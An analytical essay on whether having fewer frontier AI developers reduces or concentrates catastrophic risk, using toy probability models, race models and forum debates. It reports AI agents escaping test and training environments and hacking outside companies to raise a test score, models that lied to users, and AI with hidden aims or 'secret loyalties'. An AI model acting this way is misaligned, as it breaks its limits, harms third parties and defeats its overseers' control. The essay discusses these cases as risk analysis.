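# Does consolidating frontier AI development trade frequent small failures for rare large ones?

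## What would consolidation mean, and what trade is claimed?

Frontier developers are the organisations that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Training such a model requires running enormous numbers of specialised chips for months, so there are fewer than a dozen frontier developers, nearly all in the United States or China. Consolidation means a fall in the number of independent frontier developers, whether through cost, merger, licensing or government decision.

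People who worry about the dangers of advanced AI disagree about whether having fewer frontier developers would help. Some argue that a handful of developers are easier to watch, and that developers with fewer rivals have less reason to rush. Others answer that when one developer dominates, its failures affect everyone. Both could be right, and together they form the claim that consolidation makes failures fewer but larger.

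The claim is about both frequency (how often failures occur) and severity (how much harm each one does). Suppose a town has twenty schools, each with its own kitchen, and each kitchen serves a bad batch of chicken about once in ten years. The town has about two outbreaks of food poisoning a year, each of which sickens the children at one school. The town then replaces the kitchens with a central one that has a full-time hygiene inspector and serves a bad batch once in twenty years. Frequency drops from forty outbreaks in twenty years to one. Severity rises twentyfold because all the schools now eat the same chicken, and the local hospital may not have enough beds.

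Either half of the claim could be false. A central kitchen with no competitor may get careless even if it is inspected. If the twenty old kitchens all bought from the same farm, they could all have failed on the same day, so the town already risked a large outbreak before consolidating.

Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) asks whether Western countries should merge their efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. A single project would have no Western rival to race against and fewer security systems for a thief to break, but it would also hold much more power than any one of several projects. Forethought doubts that removing Western rivals would bring a large benefit. Teams inside one project can race each other, regulation can slow several companies down, and competition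 sometimes pushes developers to scrutinise each other's systems and publish their safety work. Forethought's best guess, held loosely, is that centralising is "probably net bad".

Other writers are more certain. CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, argues in *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* that competition keeps the American industry from becoming a "digital monoculture" and makes the country more resilient to shocks. In *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer*, the technologist and novelist Naam (2026) calls concentrated power the greatest risk and wants many AIs checking one another. Naam says that coming to believe a single AI model could by itself pose a material risk of extinction would change this view. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which failures people have in mind.

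### The failures at issue

In the mildest case, a developer releases a model that writes insecure code or gives bad medical advice, and every business that built on it inherits the fault. The severity depends on how many people rely on the model, which is distinct from how many developers exist.

The next risks are theft and misuse. A trained model consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. Forethought expects a single project to be harder to steal from, though not in every respect. It reasons that merging projects reduces the number of security systems, but that staff and buildings grow with the size of the project, and that a bigger prize draws more serious attackers, perhaps sooner. When a developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, people can misuse the model without stealing it. *Open-weight models*, a running series from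 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, includes an October 2026 test in which one such model, GLM-5.3, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack.

Loss of control means that an AI system pursues ends its developer did not intend and people can no longer correct or stop it. Racing between developers matters most for this risk. Forethought worries that a developer with rivals close behind will find it hard to invest in safety, or to pause between human-level AI and AI far beyond it, when a pause would be most valuable.

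The last kind of failure is a seizure of power by the people who run a project, and here the claimed trade looks wrong. Forethought argues that a single project makes a coup both more likely and more serious, because no rival has comparable systems and fewer independent experts could detect a "secret loyalty", a hidden disposition that makes an AI serve one person or faction. If that's right, the trade can hold only for the other kinds of failure.

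### Five routes to fewer developers

Rising training costs could consolidate frontier AI development without anyone deciding to consolidate it. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, calculated that OpenAI's GPT-4 took 10,000 times as much computation to train as its GPT-2. Another jump of that size by 2030 would need tens of millions of top-end chips, about five gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars. Belfield concluded that almost no company could pay for it, but added that this conclusion would not hold if more computation stopped producing better models. High costs could still leave more than one developer. Forethought points out that if the revenue from a frontier model is more than double the cost of training it, two developers can split the market and both cover their costs.

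Mergers and exits are the ordinary business route to consolidation. In September 2026 Cohere and Aleph Alpha agreed to merge in a deal reported at $20 billion (Deutscher, 2026, *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*). Neither company trains models at the frontier, so the merger reduces the number of companies behind the leaders but not the number of leaders. SpaceX's purchase of the AI company xAI changed xAI's owner but not the number of developers. SpaceX's AI business later rented its entire Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic, a direct competitor, which shows that a developer can partly withdraw from the race without closing.

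In the licensing sequence Belfield describes, companies first notify the government of large training runs, then submit risk assessments, and eventually need approval before they start. Companies that comply get access to advanced chips. Such a regime excludes developers that cannot meet its conditions, though it sets no maximum number of developers. Large incumbents can usually meet the conditions. *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reports a similar complaint from critics of proposals to slow AI down, that a slowdown could entrench the leading companies just as others are trying to catch up.

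In a national single project, a government deliberately consolidates development by merging its country's developers or allowing only one organisation to train the most capable models. Governments that want a role in AI for security reasons also have weaker tools, and Forethought mentions defence contracts and public-private partnerships. An international single project would consolidate development across several countries. Belfield sketches one in which the United States and its allies begin with a pilot and later absorb the remaining projects.

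These routes have different effects. Rising costs and mergers leave private companies that may still race, with no new oversight. Licensing adds oversight but may leave five licence-holders competing as hard as before. Only a single project removes the rivals, and only within its own borders. Forethought thinks a merged Western effort might well prompt China to speed up. Evidence that one route makes AI safer is therefore weak evidence about the others.

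### Three things that can be concentrated

In arguments about concentration, people often conflate three layers: who trains the models, who owns the chips and data centres, and whose models everybody uses.

The number of developers training models below the frontier has been growing. OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* counts 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. Over about three years, the number offering the best quality available at some price rose from 2 to 8. This second count includes developers of good, cheap models as well as developers of the most capable ones, so it overstates how many are at the frontier of capability, which is what matters for the gravest risks.

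Ownership of hardware, by contrast, is becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the capacity they use. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Several independent developers can therefore depend on the same few hardware owners. Further up the supply chain, Nvidia had about 90% of the market for the relevant chips in 2023, according to the OECD.

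Whether AI use is consolidating depends on what one counts. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds that the four largest model providers' share of the market fell from about 95% to 81% between early 2023 and early 2026, and OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) finds that concentration has risen since late 2022, but it counts business relationships between companies rather than sales. Consumer figures also conflict. Hale (2026), in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, reported in June that OpenAI's chatbot had lost its majority, while EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) gave it more than four-fifths of visits to six leading chatbots in September.

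The clearest illustration comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use many companies' models. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) reports that Anthropic took about 42% of the revenue there in late May 2026 on about 11% of the tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write). Chinese open-weight models had passed half of all tokens earlier in the year. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) finds that concentration among model makers on OpenRouter has risen 72% once usage is weighted by dollars. Spending is probably a better guide than token counts to where people trust AI with work that matters to them. If so, a faulty model would do the most harm at the expensive end of the market.

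### The field in late 2026

Five American developers have the most computing power: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much each was using at the end of 2025, expressed as an equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips.

| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
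| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together use 15 to 20% of the world's AI compute. The rest is spread over cloud customers, smaller developers and uses such as the systems that pick advertisements. But the two companies have been growing faster than the industry. If they hold 20% and expand a third faster than everyone else, they double their share in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. Epoch AI calls this a naïve illustration, but it does expect the two companies to consolidate the market.

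The leading Chinese developers are Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Sources disagree about how far they trail American developers. Caixin Global (2026), reporting on Stanford University's annual AI Index, described near parity, with the best American and Chinese models 2.7% apart. But a small difference in score can mean a longer lag in time. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, placed Moonshot's Kimi-K3, released in July, about one and a half months behind on a popular index weighted towards everyday usefulness, and four to five months behind on Epoch AI's broader capability index. The longer estimate deserves more weight because Epoch AI's index adjusts for how hard each test is. Epoch AI found that, on this index, American developers have made every leading model since 2023 and Chinese models have trailed by seven months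 on average. Developers also hold back some of their strongest systems, so the real gap may be wider.

Open-weight models are close behind too. Epoch AI measured an average lag of four months in the first part of 2026, and a later comparison of cyberattack skills alone found a lag of six to seven months. This limits how much consolidation can reduce misuse. If the United States had cut its developers to one this year, anyone with enough hardware could still have downloaded a model about half a year behind the best.

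The five American and four Chinese companies make nine frontier developers, or as few as three if only those in the lead are counted. In 2024, Belfield wrote that governments would need to oversee five to ten companies. Judging by the number of developers, little consolidation has happened yet.

New entrants seem unlikely to increase the number of frontier developers soon. FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* forecasts when six well-funded start-ups will first have a frontier model, meaning one in the top five on a recognised index or one that independent experts credibly judge to be of that class. The median dates are April 2031 for Safe Superintelligence, October 2031 for Reflection AI, January 2032 for Thinking Machines, 2036 for Ineffable Intelligence, 2038 for Discovery Loop and 2039 for AMI Labs. The median forecast for Thinking Machines, the best-equipped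 of the six, is 0.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2028, less than half the 1.9 gigawatts OpenAI had at the end of 2025.

The intervals around these dates are very wide. Safe Superintelligence's runs from November 2027 to July 2039, and for four of the six the late end is "never". FutureSearch also expects OpenAI or Anthropic to build superintelligence before any of the six matters, and readers who doubt that will see more room for newcomers. DeepSeek is the obvious counterexample to pessimism about entry. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* reports that it went from nothing to 13% of the market in eighteen months.

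## How does the number of developers change the odds and the size of failures?

Five American companies lead in computing power, so this example uses five developers. Suppose each has a 10% chance of a serious failure during one generation of models. Now suppose they merge into one developer that serves all their users and also has a 10% chance of a serious failure. The 10% figure is made up, and the example assumes that one developer's failure doesn't make another's more likely, which may well be untrue. The example still shows which assumptions determine whether consolidation helps.

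Each of the five developers gets through the generation safely with probability 0.9. All five get through with probability 0.9⁵ = 0.59, which leaves a 41% chance that at least one fails. All five fail with probability 0.1⁵ = 0.00001, or 0.001%. The chance that a given pair fails while the other three get through is 0.1² × 0.9³ = 0.00729. There are ten possible pairs, so the chance that exactly two developers fail is 7.29%.

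| Developers that fail | Chance | Harm if proportional to the share failing | Harm if it rises with the square of that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59.049% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 32.805% | 20% | 4% |
| 2 | 7.29% | 40% | 16% |
| 3 | 0.81% | 60% | 36% |
| 4 | 0.045% | 80% | 64% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 100% | 100% |

### The pure trade

If each developer has a fifth of the customers, and a failure hurts only the customers of the developer that failed, then harm is proportional to the share of developers that fail. Multiplying each chance in the table by the harm in the third column and adding the results gives an average harm of 6.561 + 2.916 + 0.486 + 0.036 + 0.001 = 10% of the maximum. The single developer does the maximum harm 10% of the time and none otherwise, so its average is also 10%.

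Only the spread of losses differs. With five developers, at least one fails about every two and a half generations (1 ÷ 0.41), and four times out of five only one does. With one developer, a failure happens every ten generations on average and affects everyone. The chance that losses exceed half the maximum in a single generation is 0.86% with five developers and 10% with one.

In its simplest form, the claimed trade leaves total harm over a very long run unchanged. But nobody gets a very long run with advanced AI, and five losses of a fifth of what is at stake are usually easier to recover from than one loss of everything.

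### When large failures are disproportionately bad

In the school example, a bad batch from the central kitchen could fill the hospital. Something similar could happen with AI. If one developer's model goes down or turns out to be faulty, its customers can switch to another developer's, and the damage stays small, but they have nothing to switch to if every model fails at once.

A simple way to represent this is to let harm rise with the square of the share that fails. One failure in five then does 4% of the maximum harm (0.2²), and two failures do 16% (0.4²). Multiplying the chances by the fourth column gives an average harm of 1.3122 + 1.1664 + 0.2916 + 0.0288 + 0.001 = 2.8%. The single developer still averages 10%, because its failures are always total. To match the five developers' average, it would have to cut its chance of failing to 2.8%, making it about 3.6 times (10 ÷ 2.8) less likely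 to fail than each developer it replaced. The town's central kitchen was only twice as safe as an ordinary school kitchen, which would not be enough here.

The more steeply harm rises with a developer's share, the safer a single developer has to be. If harm grows with the cube of the share, five developers average 0.93%, and the single developer must be almost eleven times less likely to fail.

Most of the benefit of having several developers comes from the first few. With squared harm, average harm is 10% with one developer, 5.5% with two, 4% with three, 2.8% with five and 1.9% with ten. The formula is p² + p(1 − p)/n, where p is each developer's chance of failing and n is the number of developers. On this assumption, a merger that takes the field from ten developers to five raises average harm by 0.9 percentage points, compared with 4.5 for one that takes it from two to one.

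### When one failure is enough

The size of some harms doesn't depend on the market share of the developer whose model causes them. If a terrorist uses a model from one of five developers to design a contagious disease, the disease also infects the other four developers' customers. An AI system that escapes its developer's control likewise threatens everyone. These are weakest-link risks, in which one developer's failure is enough to cause the full harm.

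Now the five developers do the maximum harm whenever any of them fails, which is 41% of the time, while the single developer does it 10% of the time. The single developer is therefore the better choice as long as its chance of failing stays below 41%, about four times the chance for each of the five. For the five to match a single developer at 10%, each would have to cut its chance of failing to about 2.1%, since 0.979 to the fifth power is about 0.9.

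Under this assumption about harm, each extra developer raises the chance of disaster, which is 19% with two developers, 27% with three and 65% with ten. Of all the assumptions about harm, this one gives the strongest case for consolidation, and that case doesn't require a lone developer to be more careful.

### When one success is enough

Having more developers can also make harm less likely. Suppose the danger is that nobody works out how to keep very capable AI under control, and that once one developer finds a method, the others copy it. Then the harm occurs only if all five fail. The chance of that is 0.001%, compared with 10% for the single developer. To match that, the single developer would have to become 10,000 times less likely to fail.

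The 0.001% figure depends more on the assumption that developers fail independently than any other number here. If there were even a 1% chance of the same mistake defeating all five developers, the chance of all five failing would rise to about 1%. That would still be lower than the risk with one developer, but only by a factor of about ten.

A commenter on Forethought's essay about a single Western project used fusion research to illustrate what a field loses when it narrows. In the 1960s there were many small fusion projects, and researchers learned quickly. Then advocates of one large reactor design, the tokamak, won most of the government money for about half a century. In the commenter's view, better designs probably exist but were never found because nobody funded the search. Another reader replied that the causation more likely runs the other way, with fusion centralising because it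 was hard. We can't rerun history to see how fusion would have developed with more varied funding, so the case shows only that narrowing could harm a field.

The table below lists the break-even points, including one for harm that rises steeply with the first failure and then levels off (the square root of the share). A single developer's average harm equals its chance of failing, so one figure represents both.

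| How harm depends on failures | Average harm with five developers, and the chance of failing below which one developer is better |
|---|---|
| Full harm only if all five fail | 0.001% |
| Rises with the cube of the share failing | 0.93% |
| Rises with the square | 2.8% |
| Proportional | 10% |
| Rises with the square root | 20% |
| Full harm if any one fails | 41% |

The break-even point differs by a factor of about 40,000 between the top and bottom rows, even though the developers' level of care is the same in both. People can therefore agree on how competent the developers are and still reach opposite conclusions about consolidation.

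### Draws from an urn

Much of the discussion under Forethought's essay was about which row of that table describes advanced AI. The researcher Aaron Scher argued for the bottom row. Scher compared building an AGI to drawing from an urn of aligned AIs, which pursue the goals people meant them to have, and misaligned ones, which don't. Each additional project is another draw, so more projects make a misaligned AI more likely. Scher wants humanity to run a risk of, say, 5% as few times as it has to. Five draws at 5% each give a 23% chance of at least one misaligned AI.

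Racing between developers would make this worse by increasing the share of bad balls, but Scher's point holds without any racing. The point assumes that a bad ball would do more harm than a good ball can prevent. Scher thinks it would, because attack is easier than defence when the target is humanity. People die easily and permanently, and an attacker could probably gain control by threatening a small number of them. Scher doubts that a three-month lead would help much if one project built an aligned AI and another then built a misaligned one.

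In a separate discussion, Scher added that AI far beyond human ability might compress a century of technology into about five years, and that aligned AIs would have to defend the world against every lethal invention that resulted. This creates a second weakest-link problem within the first. If ten such inventions appeared and the defenders had a 90% chance of stopping each, they would stop all ten only 35% of the time. Scher concedes that killing everyone with present technology would be hard and that some defences would work, though most of those are forms of central control over computing power.

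Rose Hadshar, who wrote Forethought's essay with Tom Davidson, called the urn argument important and made two replies. The first was that more projects also mean more attempts at alignment, so it is not obvious that adding projects does net harm, at least when going from one to two or three. The second was that Hadshar worried more about a misaligned AI with no equal than about one surrounded by powerful aligned AIs.

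Davidson also argued that Scher was assuming "one bad apple spoils the bunch", when it is also plausible that "one good apple saves the bunch". One responsible developer could find and share an alignment method that works on very capable systems, produce convincing experiments showing that ordinary training leads AIs to seek power, or show that careful development is commercially viable, which would take away an excuse other developers have for being less careful. Scher estimated that, if they happened, these would have a 75%, 30% and 20% chance respectively of meaningfully changing catastrophic risk, but doubted that a company would share a valuable secret with its rivals. Davidson answered that even an unshared solution would help, because its owner could use an aligned AI to gather evidence about whether other AIs were aligned.

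Davidson would rather have five projects, two of which have solved alignment, than one project with a two-in-five chance of having solved it. If one project that has solved alignment is enough to keep the world safe, the five-project world is certain to be safe and the one-project world has a 40% chance. If one project that hasn't solved it is enough to cause a catastrophe, the five-project world is certain to have one, while the one-project world still has a 40% chance of being safe. Two people who disagree about which assumption holds could therefore choose different worlds even if they agree on every fact about the projects.

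Davidson concluded that the answer changes over time. At the capability levels of the time and for a few years after, one good project helps much more than one bad project hurts. That could easily reverse once AI is powerful enough to design world-ending weapons. This seems right, because a chatbot that lies does limited damage and can be replaced using a rival's better method, while a released pathogen can't be recalled.

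In a later exchange under Forethought's essay, Davidson had become more worried about racing but still thought that two projects were probably better than one, and also that two were probably better than six. Davidson gave no calculation, but a simple one produces the same ranking. Suppose any misaligned AI does full harm, each project has a 10% chance of building one, and a project without rivals also has a 20% chance of seizing power. The outcome is then bad 28% of the time with one project (1 − 0.9 × 0.8), 19% with two and 47% with six. If the 10% chance of misalignment stays fixed, two projects are safer than one whenever a project without rivals has more than a 10% chance of seizing power.

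The urn argument has a gap, because the risk depends on how many risky models are trained, not on how many developers train them. A single developer that trains five models in a row, each with a 10% chance of disaster, runs the same 41% risk as five developers that train one each. Scher's proposal addresses this by having the project pause after each run to check the model and use the aligned AIs to make the next run safer. If each pause halved the risk of the next run, five runs would carry an 18% risk. But a regulator could impose the same pauses on several developers. Scher counts regulation that strict as centralisation, while Davidson uses the word only for a single project that does all the initial training. Under either definition, the urn argument supports fewer risky training runs, and it supports fewer developers only as a way to achieve that.

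### When the most optimistic developer decides

Developers also make choices, such as whether to publish the weights of a dangerous model. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed that when any one of several well-meaning agents can take a step alone, the step is taken more often than it should be. They named this the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions. Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner of an auction may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less. One of Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg's historical cases is Thomas Austin, who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so but hadn't. The rabbits later destroyed large areas of farmland.

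In the model, each agent estimates a step's true value with some random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. Suppose the true value is −1, so the step is harmful, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent wrongly acts 16% of the time. The chance that at least one of N agents acts is 1 − (1 − 0.16)^N, which is about 50% with four agents and 58% with five.

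The unilateralist's curse has the same formula as weakest-link risk, but Scher points out that the situations differ. In the urn model, every project acts and each act has its own outcome, whereas under the curse all the agents are considering the same act, and extra agents matter because they disagree about it. The curse therefore does no damage when the act is good. If the act's true value is +1, a lone agent fails to act 16% of the time, while five agents almost never all fail to act.

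The curse also applies when any one agent can block a plan, as each permanent member of the UN Security Council can with its veto. Any one developer could likewise block a joint pause in AI development that needs all five. If the pause is worth +1 and each developer judges it with the same errors, there is a 58% chance that at least one wrongly refuses.

Developers can reduce this risk without merging. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that agents share what they know, or that each becomes more cautious as the number of others who could act grows. When true values and errors both follow a standard bell curve, two agents do best if each acts only on estimates above 0.54, and four agents do best with a threshold of 1. With that threshold, four agents take the harmful step worth −1 about 9% of the time, compared with 50% if each acts on any positive estimate.

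*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that sensible agents would become cautious on their own. An agent's choice matters only if nobody else acts, in which case the others probably saw a reason not to. In the post's example, 15 agents each have a 75% chance of judging correctly whether publishing a paper would do good. If they all follow their own judgement, a harmful paper gets published 99% of the time. If they reason about one another, an agent who likes the paper publishes it only about 15% of the time, and the group's error rate falls to about 43%. The post acknowledges that this is still bad, and a majority vote would bring the error rate below 2%.

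Five developers who decide by majority vote do much better than a single developer, although five who decide separately do much worse. In the five-agent case with a true value of −1, a majority misjudges the step only 3% of the time, against 16% for a lone agent. The curse is therefore a reason for developers to coordinate, but consolidation loses the extra opinions that make coordination valuable.

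Too much caution also has costs. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends unilateral action and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support their advice to conform.

### What small failures teach

The comparison so far assumes that developers learn nothing from earlier failures. Suppose instead that the first failure anywhere teaches every developer enough to halve its chance of failing, from 10% to 5%. With five developers, the first failure usually comes within two or three generations and usually does a fifth of the maximum harm. With a single developer, it takes ten generations on average and does the maximum harm. Over ten generations, if harm is proportional to the share of developers that fail, five developers do 0.62 times the harm of one full-scale failure on average, and a single developer does 0.83 times. Without learning, the two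 averages would be equal.

This works only if people survive the failure, notice it and respond to it. With a weakest-link risk, the first failure may leave nobody to learn from it. Failures may also go unnoticed, because a model that hides its aims may behave well in everyday use. In the discussion under Forethought's essay, Davidson accepted that customers might not see a run of early failures, but thought that developers could catch such models in the laboratory and that the evidence would push every project to check for the problem. Davidson argued that this evidence would be less likely to emerge if four of the top five developers closed. Scher expected the evidence to remain unclear and disputed.

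Scher later observed that several companies had released models that blatantly lied, and that many customers, including Scher, switched to them anyway because they were more capable. Davidson agreed that this was discouraging, but only slightly, because a government-led project would probably do little better by default.

Rare failures provide little evidence of how likely they are. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a single developer's chance of failure per generation has fallen to 2.8%, the break-even point for squared harm, or is still 10%. Ten generations without a failure would occur 75% of the time at 2.8%, but also 35% of the time at 10%. After seeing them, a regulator who began with even odds would be only 68% confident that the chance was 2.8%. Ruling out a chance above 2.8% with 95% confidence would take 106 generations without a failure, and the models would have changed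 greatly long before then.

Five developers, each with a 10% chance of failing per generation, would produce about five failures in the same ten generations, enough for a rough estimate of how often one developer fails. All five would almost certainly not fail in the same generation during that time, so the 0.001% chance of that happening would still come from multiplying their individual chances, which is correct only if they fail independently.

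## Do developers with fewer rivals take more care?

The calculations in the previous section mostly used the same 10% chance of failure for every developer, however many rivals it had. Many supporters of consolidation think that rivals raise that chance, because a developer that stops to test a model may lose its place to one that doesn't. If so, reducing the number of developers also makes the remaining ones more careful.

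### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of this idea. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and only its precautions affect the risk of disaster. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

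Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. The cut also adds ε to its chance of causing a disaster if it wins, which happens 1/n of the time when there are n teams. The teams settle where the gain balances the added risk, at s = µ/(en), or at complete safety if that exceeds 1. Teams therefore take less care when there are more of them. A team in a crowded race will probably lose, so its recklessness will probably never matter, while a little extra speed is worth as much to it as in a smaller race.

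Setting µ = 2 and e = 1 in the model's formulas gives the following chances of disaster. With µ = 2, the gap in capability between two teams can be up to twice what a team gains by dropping all its precautions.

| Teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
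| 10 | 80% | 82% | 82% |

The race is more dangerous when every team's capability is public. The most capable team then wins, and it takes only as much care as it can without giving the runner-up a reason to try to win by taking less. Its safety level equals its lead divided by e. Adding teams tends to lower safety because the top two tend to be closer in capability in a larger field. A merger between two trailing teams would therefore change nothing unless it produced a stronger runner-up, in which case the leader would take less care.

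In one case, adding teams lowers the risk. When µ is 6, e is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the chance of disaster is 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Only weak teams cut corners here, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

When nobody knows any team's capability, the risk of disaster depends on enmity (e) multiplied by the number of teams (n), so halving either has the same effect. With five teams and µ = 2, cutting e from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk from 60% to 20%. Armstrong and colleagues recommend mergers, but also suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims.

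### What the model leaves out

In this model, a team with no rivals has no reason to hurry, so it chooses complete safety and never causes a disaster. That result depends on assuming that nobody makes an honest mistake, grows complacent or lacks the knowledge to build a safe AI at any speed. The model therefore can't show that a developer without rivals would be safe, though it can explain why rivals would make a developer less careful. It also leaves out the losing teams' AIs, which in Scher's urn argument are just as dangerous as the winner's.

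The model also assumes that safety always slows development. In *AI arms race*, a discussion of the model on the forum LessWrong, a commenter suggested that teams may need some kinds of safety for their AI to work in the real world. *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives two examples from the company. Training on human feedback was a safety technique that also made the early AI assistants possible. Progress on models that reason in writing then let researchers monitor that reasoning for signs of bad intent. But some precautions do slow developers down, such as holding back a finished model for three months of tests.

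The same commenter proposed adding a government regulator. If it could enforce a safety level of at least 0.9 on every team, the chance of disaster could not exceed 10%, whether there were two teams or ten.

### Signs of pressure

In 2026 developers began to describe their situation in much the same terms as the model. On 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reported that OpenAI followed a week later with a call for an international organisation that could slow development when necessary. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and hacked at least two other companies, including the model-sharing site Hugging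 Face, to get a better score on a cybersecurity test.

A week later, more than 1,200 employees of leading developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signers included Pachocki and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that a slowdown would need, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. The statement describes every company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" (text reproduced by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).

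Pachocki went further in September, writing that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". Scaling means training models with ever more computing power. Two days later, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced that they were leaving Anthropic. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports Coxon's view that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence".

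Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, doubts that the pressure is so hard to resist. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei are among those who say they are caught in the race. Grace asks what would stop four such powerful people from agreeing to pause, or from approaching China's leader about it. It's a fair question, and an executive who would rather not slow down has an obvious reason to claim that rivals make it impossible. But many of those who signed the statement are ordinary employees who have less need of an excuse, and Coxon left a job over it. The pressure is probably real, even if the people at the top could do more about it.

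### Has the pressure made AI less safe?

A good test would compare how careful developers were before and after the number of close rivals changed. That number has barely changed so far, so the evidence is indirect.

Some evidence supports the race model. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to manage dangerous capabilities, to say that it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A developer with no rivals would have no use for that clause. But OpenAI also promised to check first that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and the clause alone doesn't show that OpenAI has adjusted its requirements.

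Pachocki's essay contains stronger evidence. OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, because it believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier. Its rivals are therefore part of the reason for this research. Yet Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes that greatly accelerating research isn't necessarily the right thing for the field to do collectively.

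People who left OpenAI have blamed commercial pressure too. Jan Leike, who led its alignment work, resigned in May 2024 and said that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products" (Felstead, 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*). Another safety researcher, who resigned a few months later, warned that developers who cut corners to catch up push everyone else to speed up.

Other evidence counts against the race model, in which a team with rivals this close would not have stopped. Altman said that the Hugging Face breach forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. In September, OpenAI also paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped a training environment. The company said this pause came "at a real competitive cost" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The first pause can't have set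 OpenAI back very far, though, because it released GPT-6 Astra, a major new model, about six weeks after it disclosed the breach.

Other facts are harder to interpret. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that OpenAI's safety monitoring adds 20% to its use of computing power. That is a substantial amount, but nobody knows whether OpenAI would use more or less for monitoring if it had fewer rivals. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, has criticised OpenAI for trying to weaken or defeat state proposals for compulsory outside audits. A developer might do that to save time in a race, but a monopolist might also do it to avoid scrutiny.

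There is much stronger evidence that competition puts pressure on developers than that it has reduced safety. So far, competition seems to have had more effect on what developers work on and how fast they go than on whether they respond to an obvious accident. A gradual loss of care would be harder for outsiders to see.

### Slowing down together

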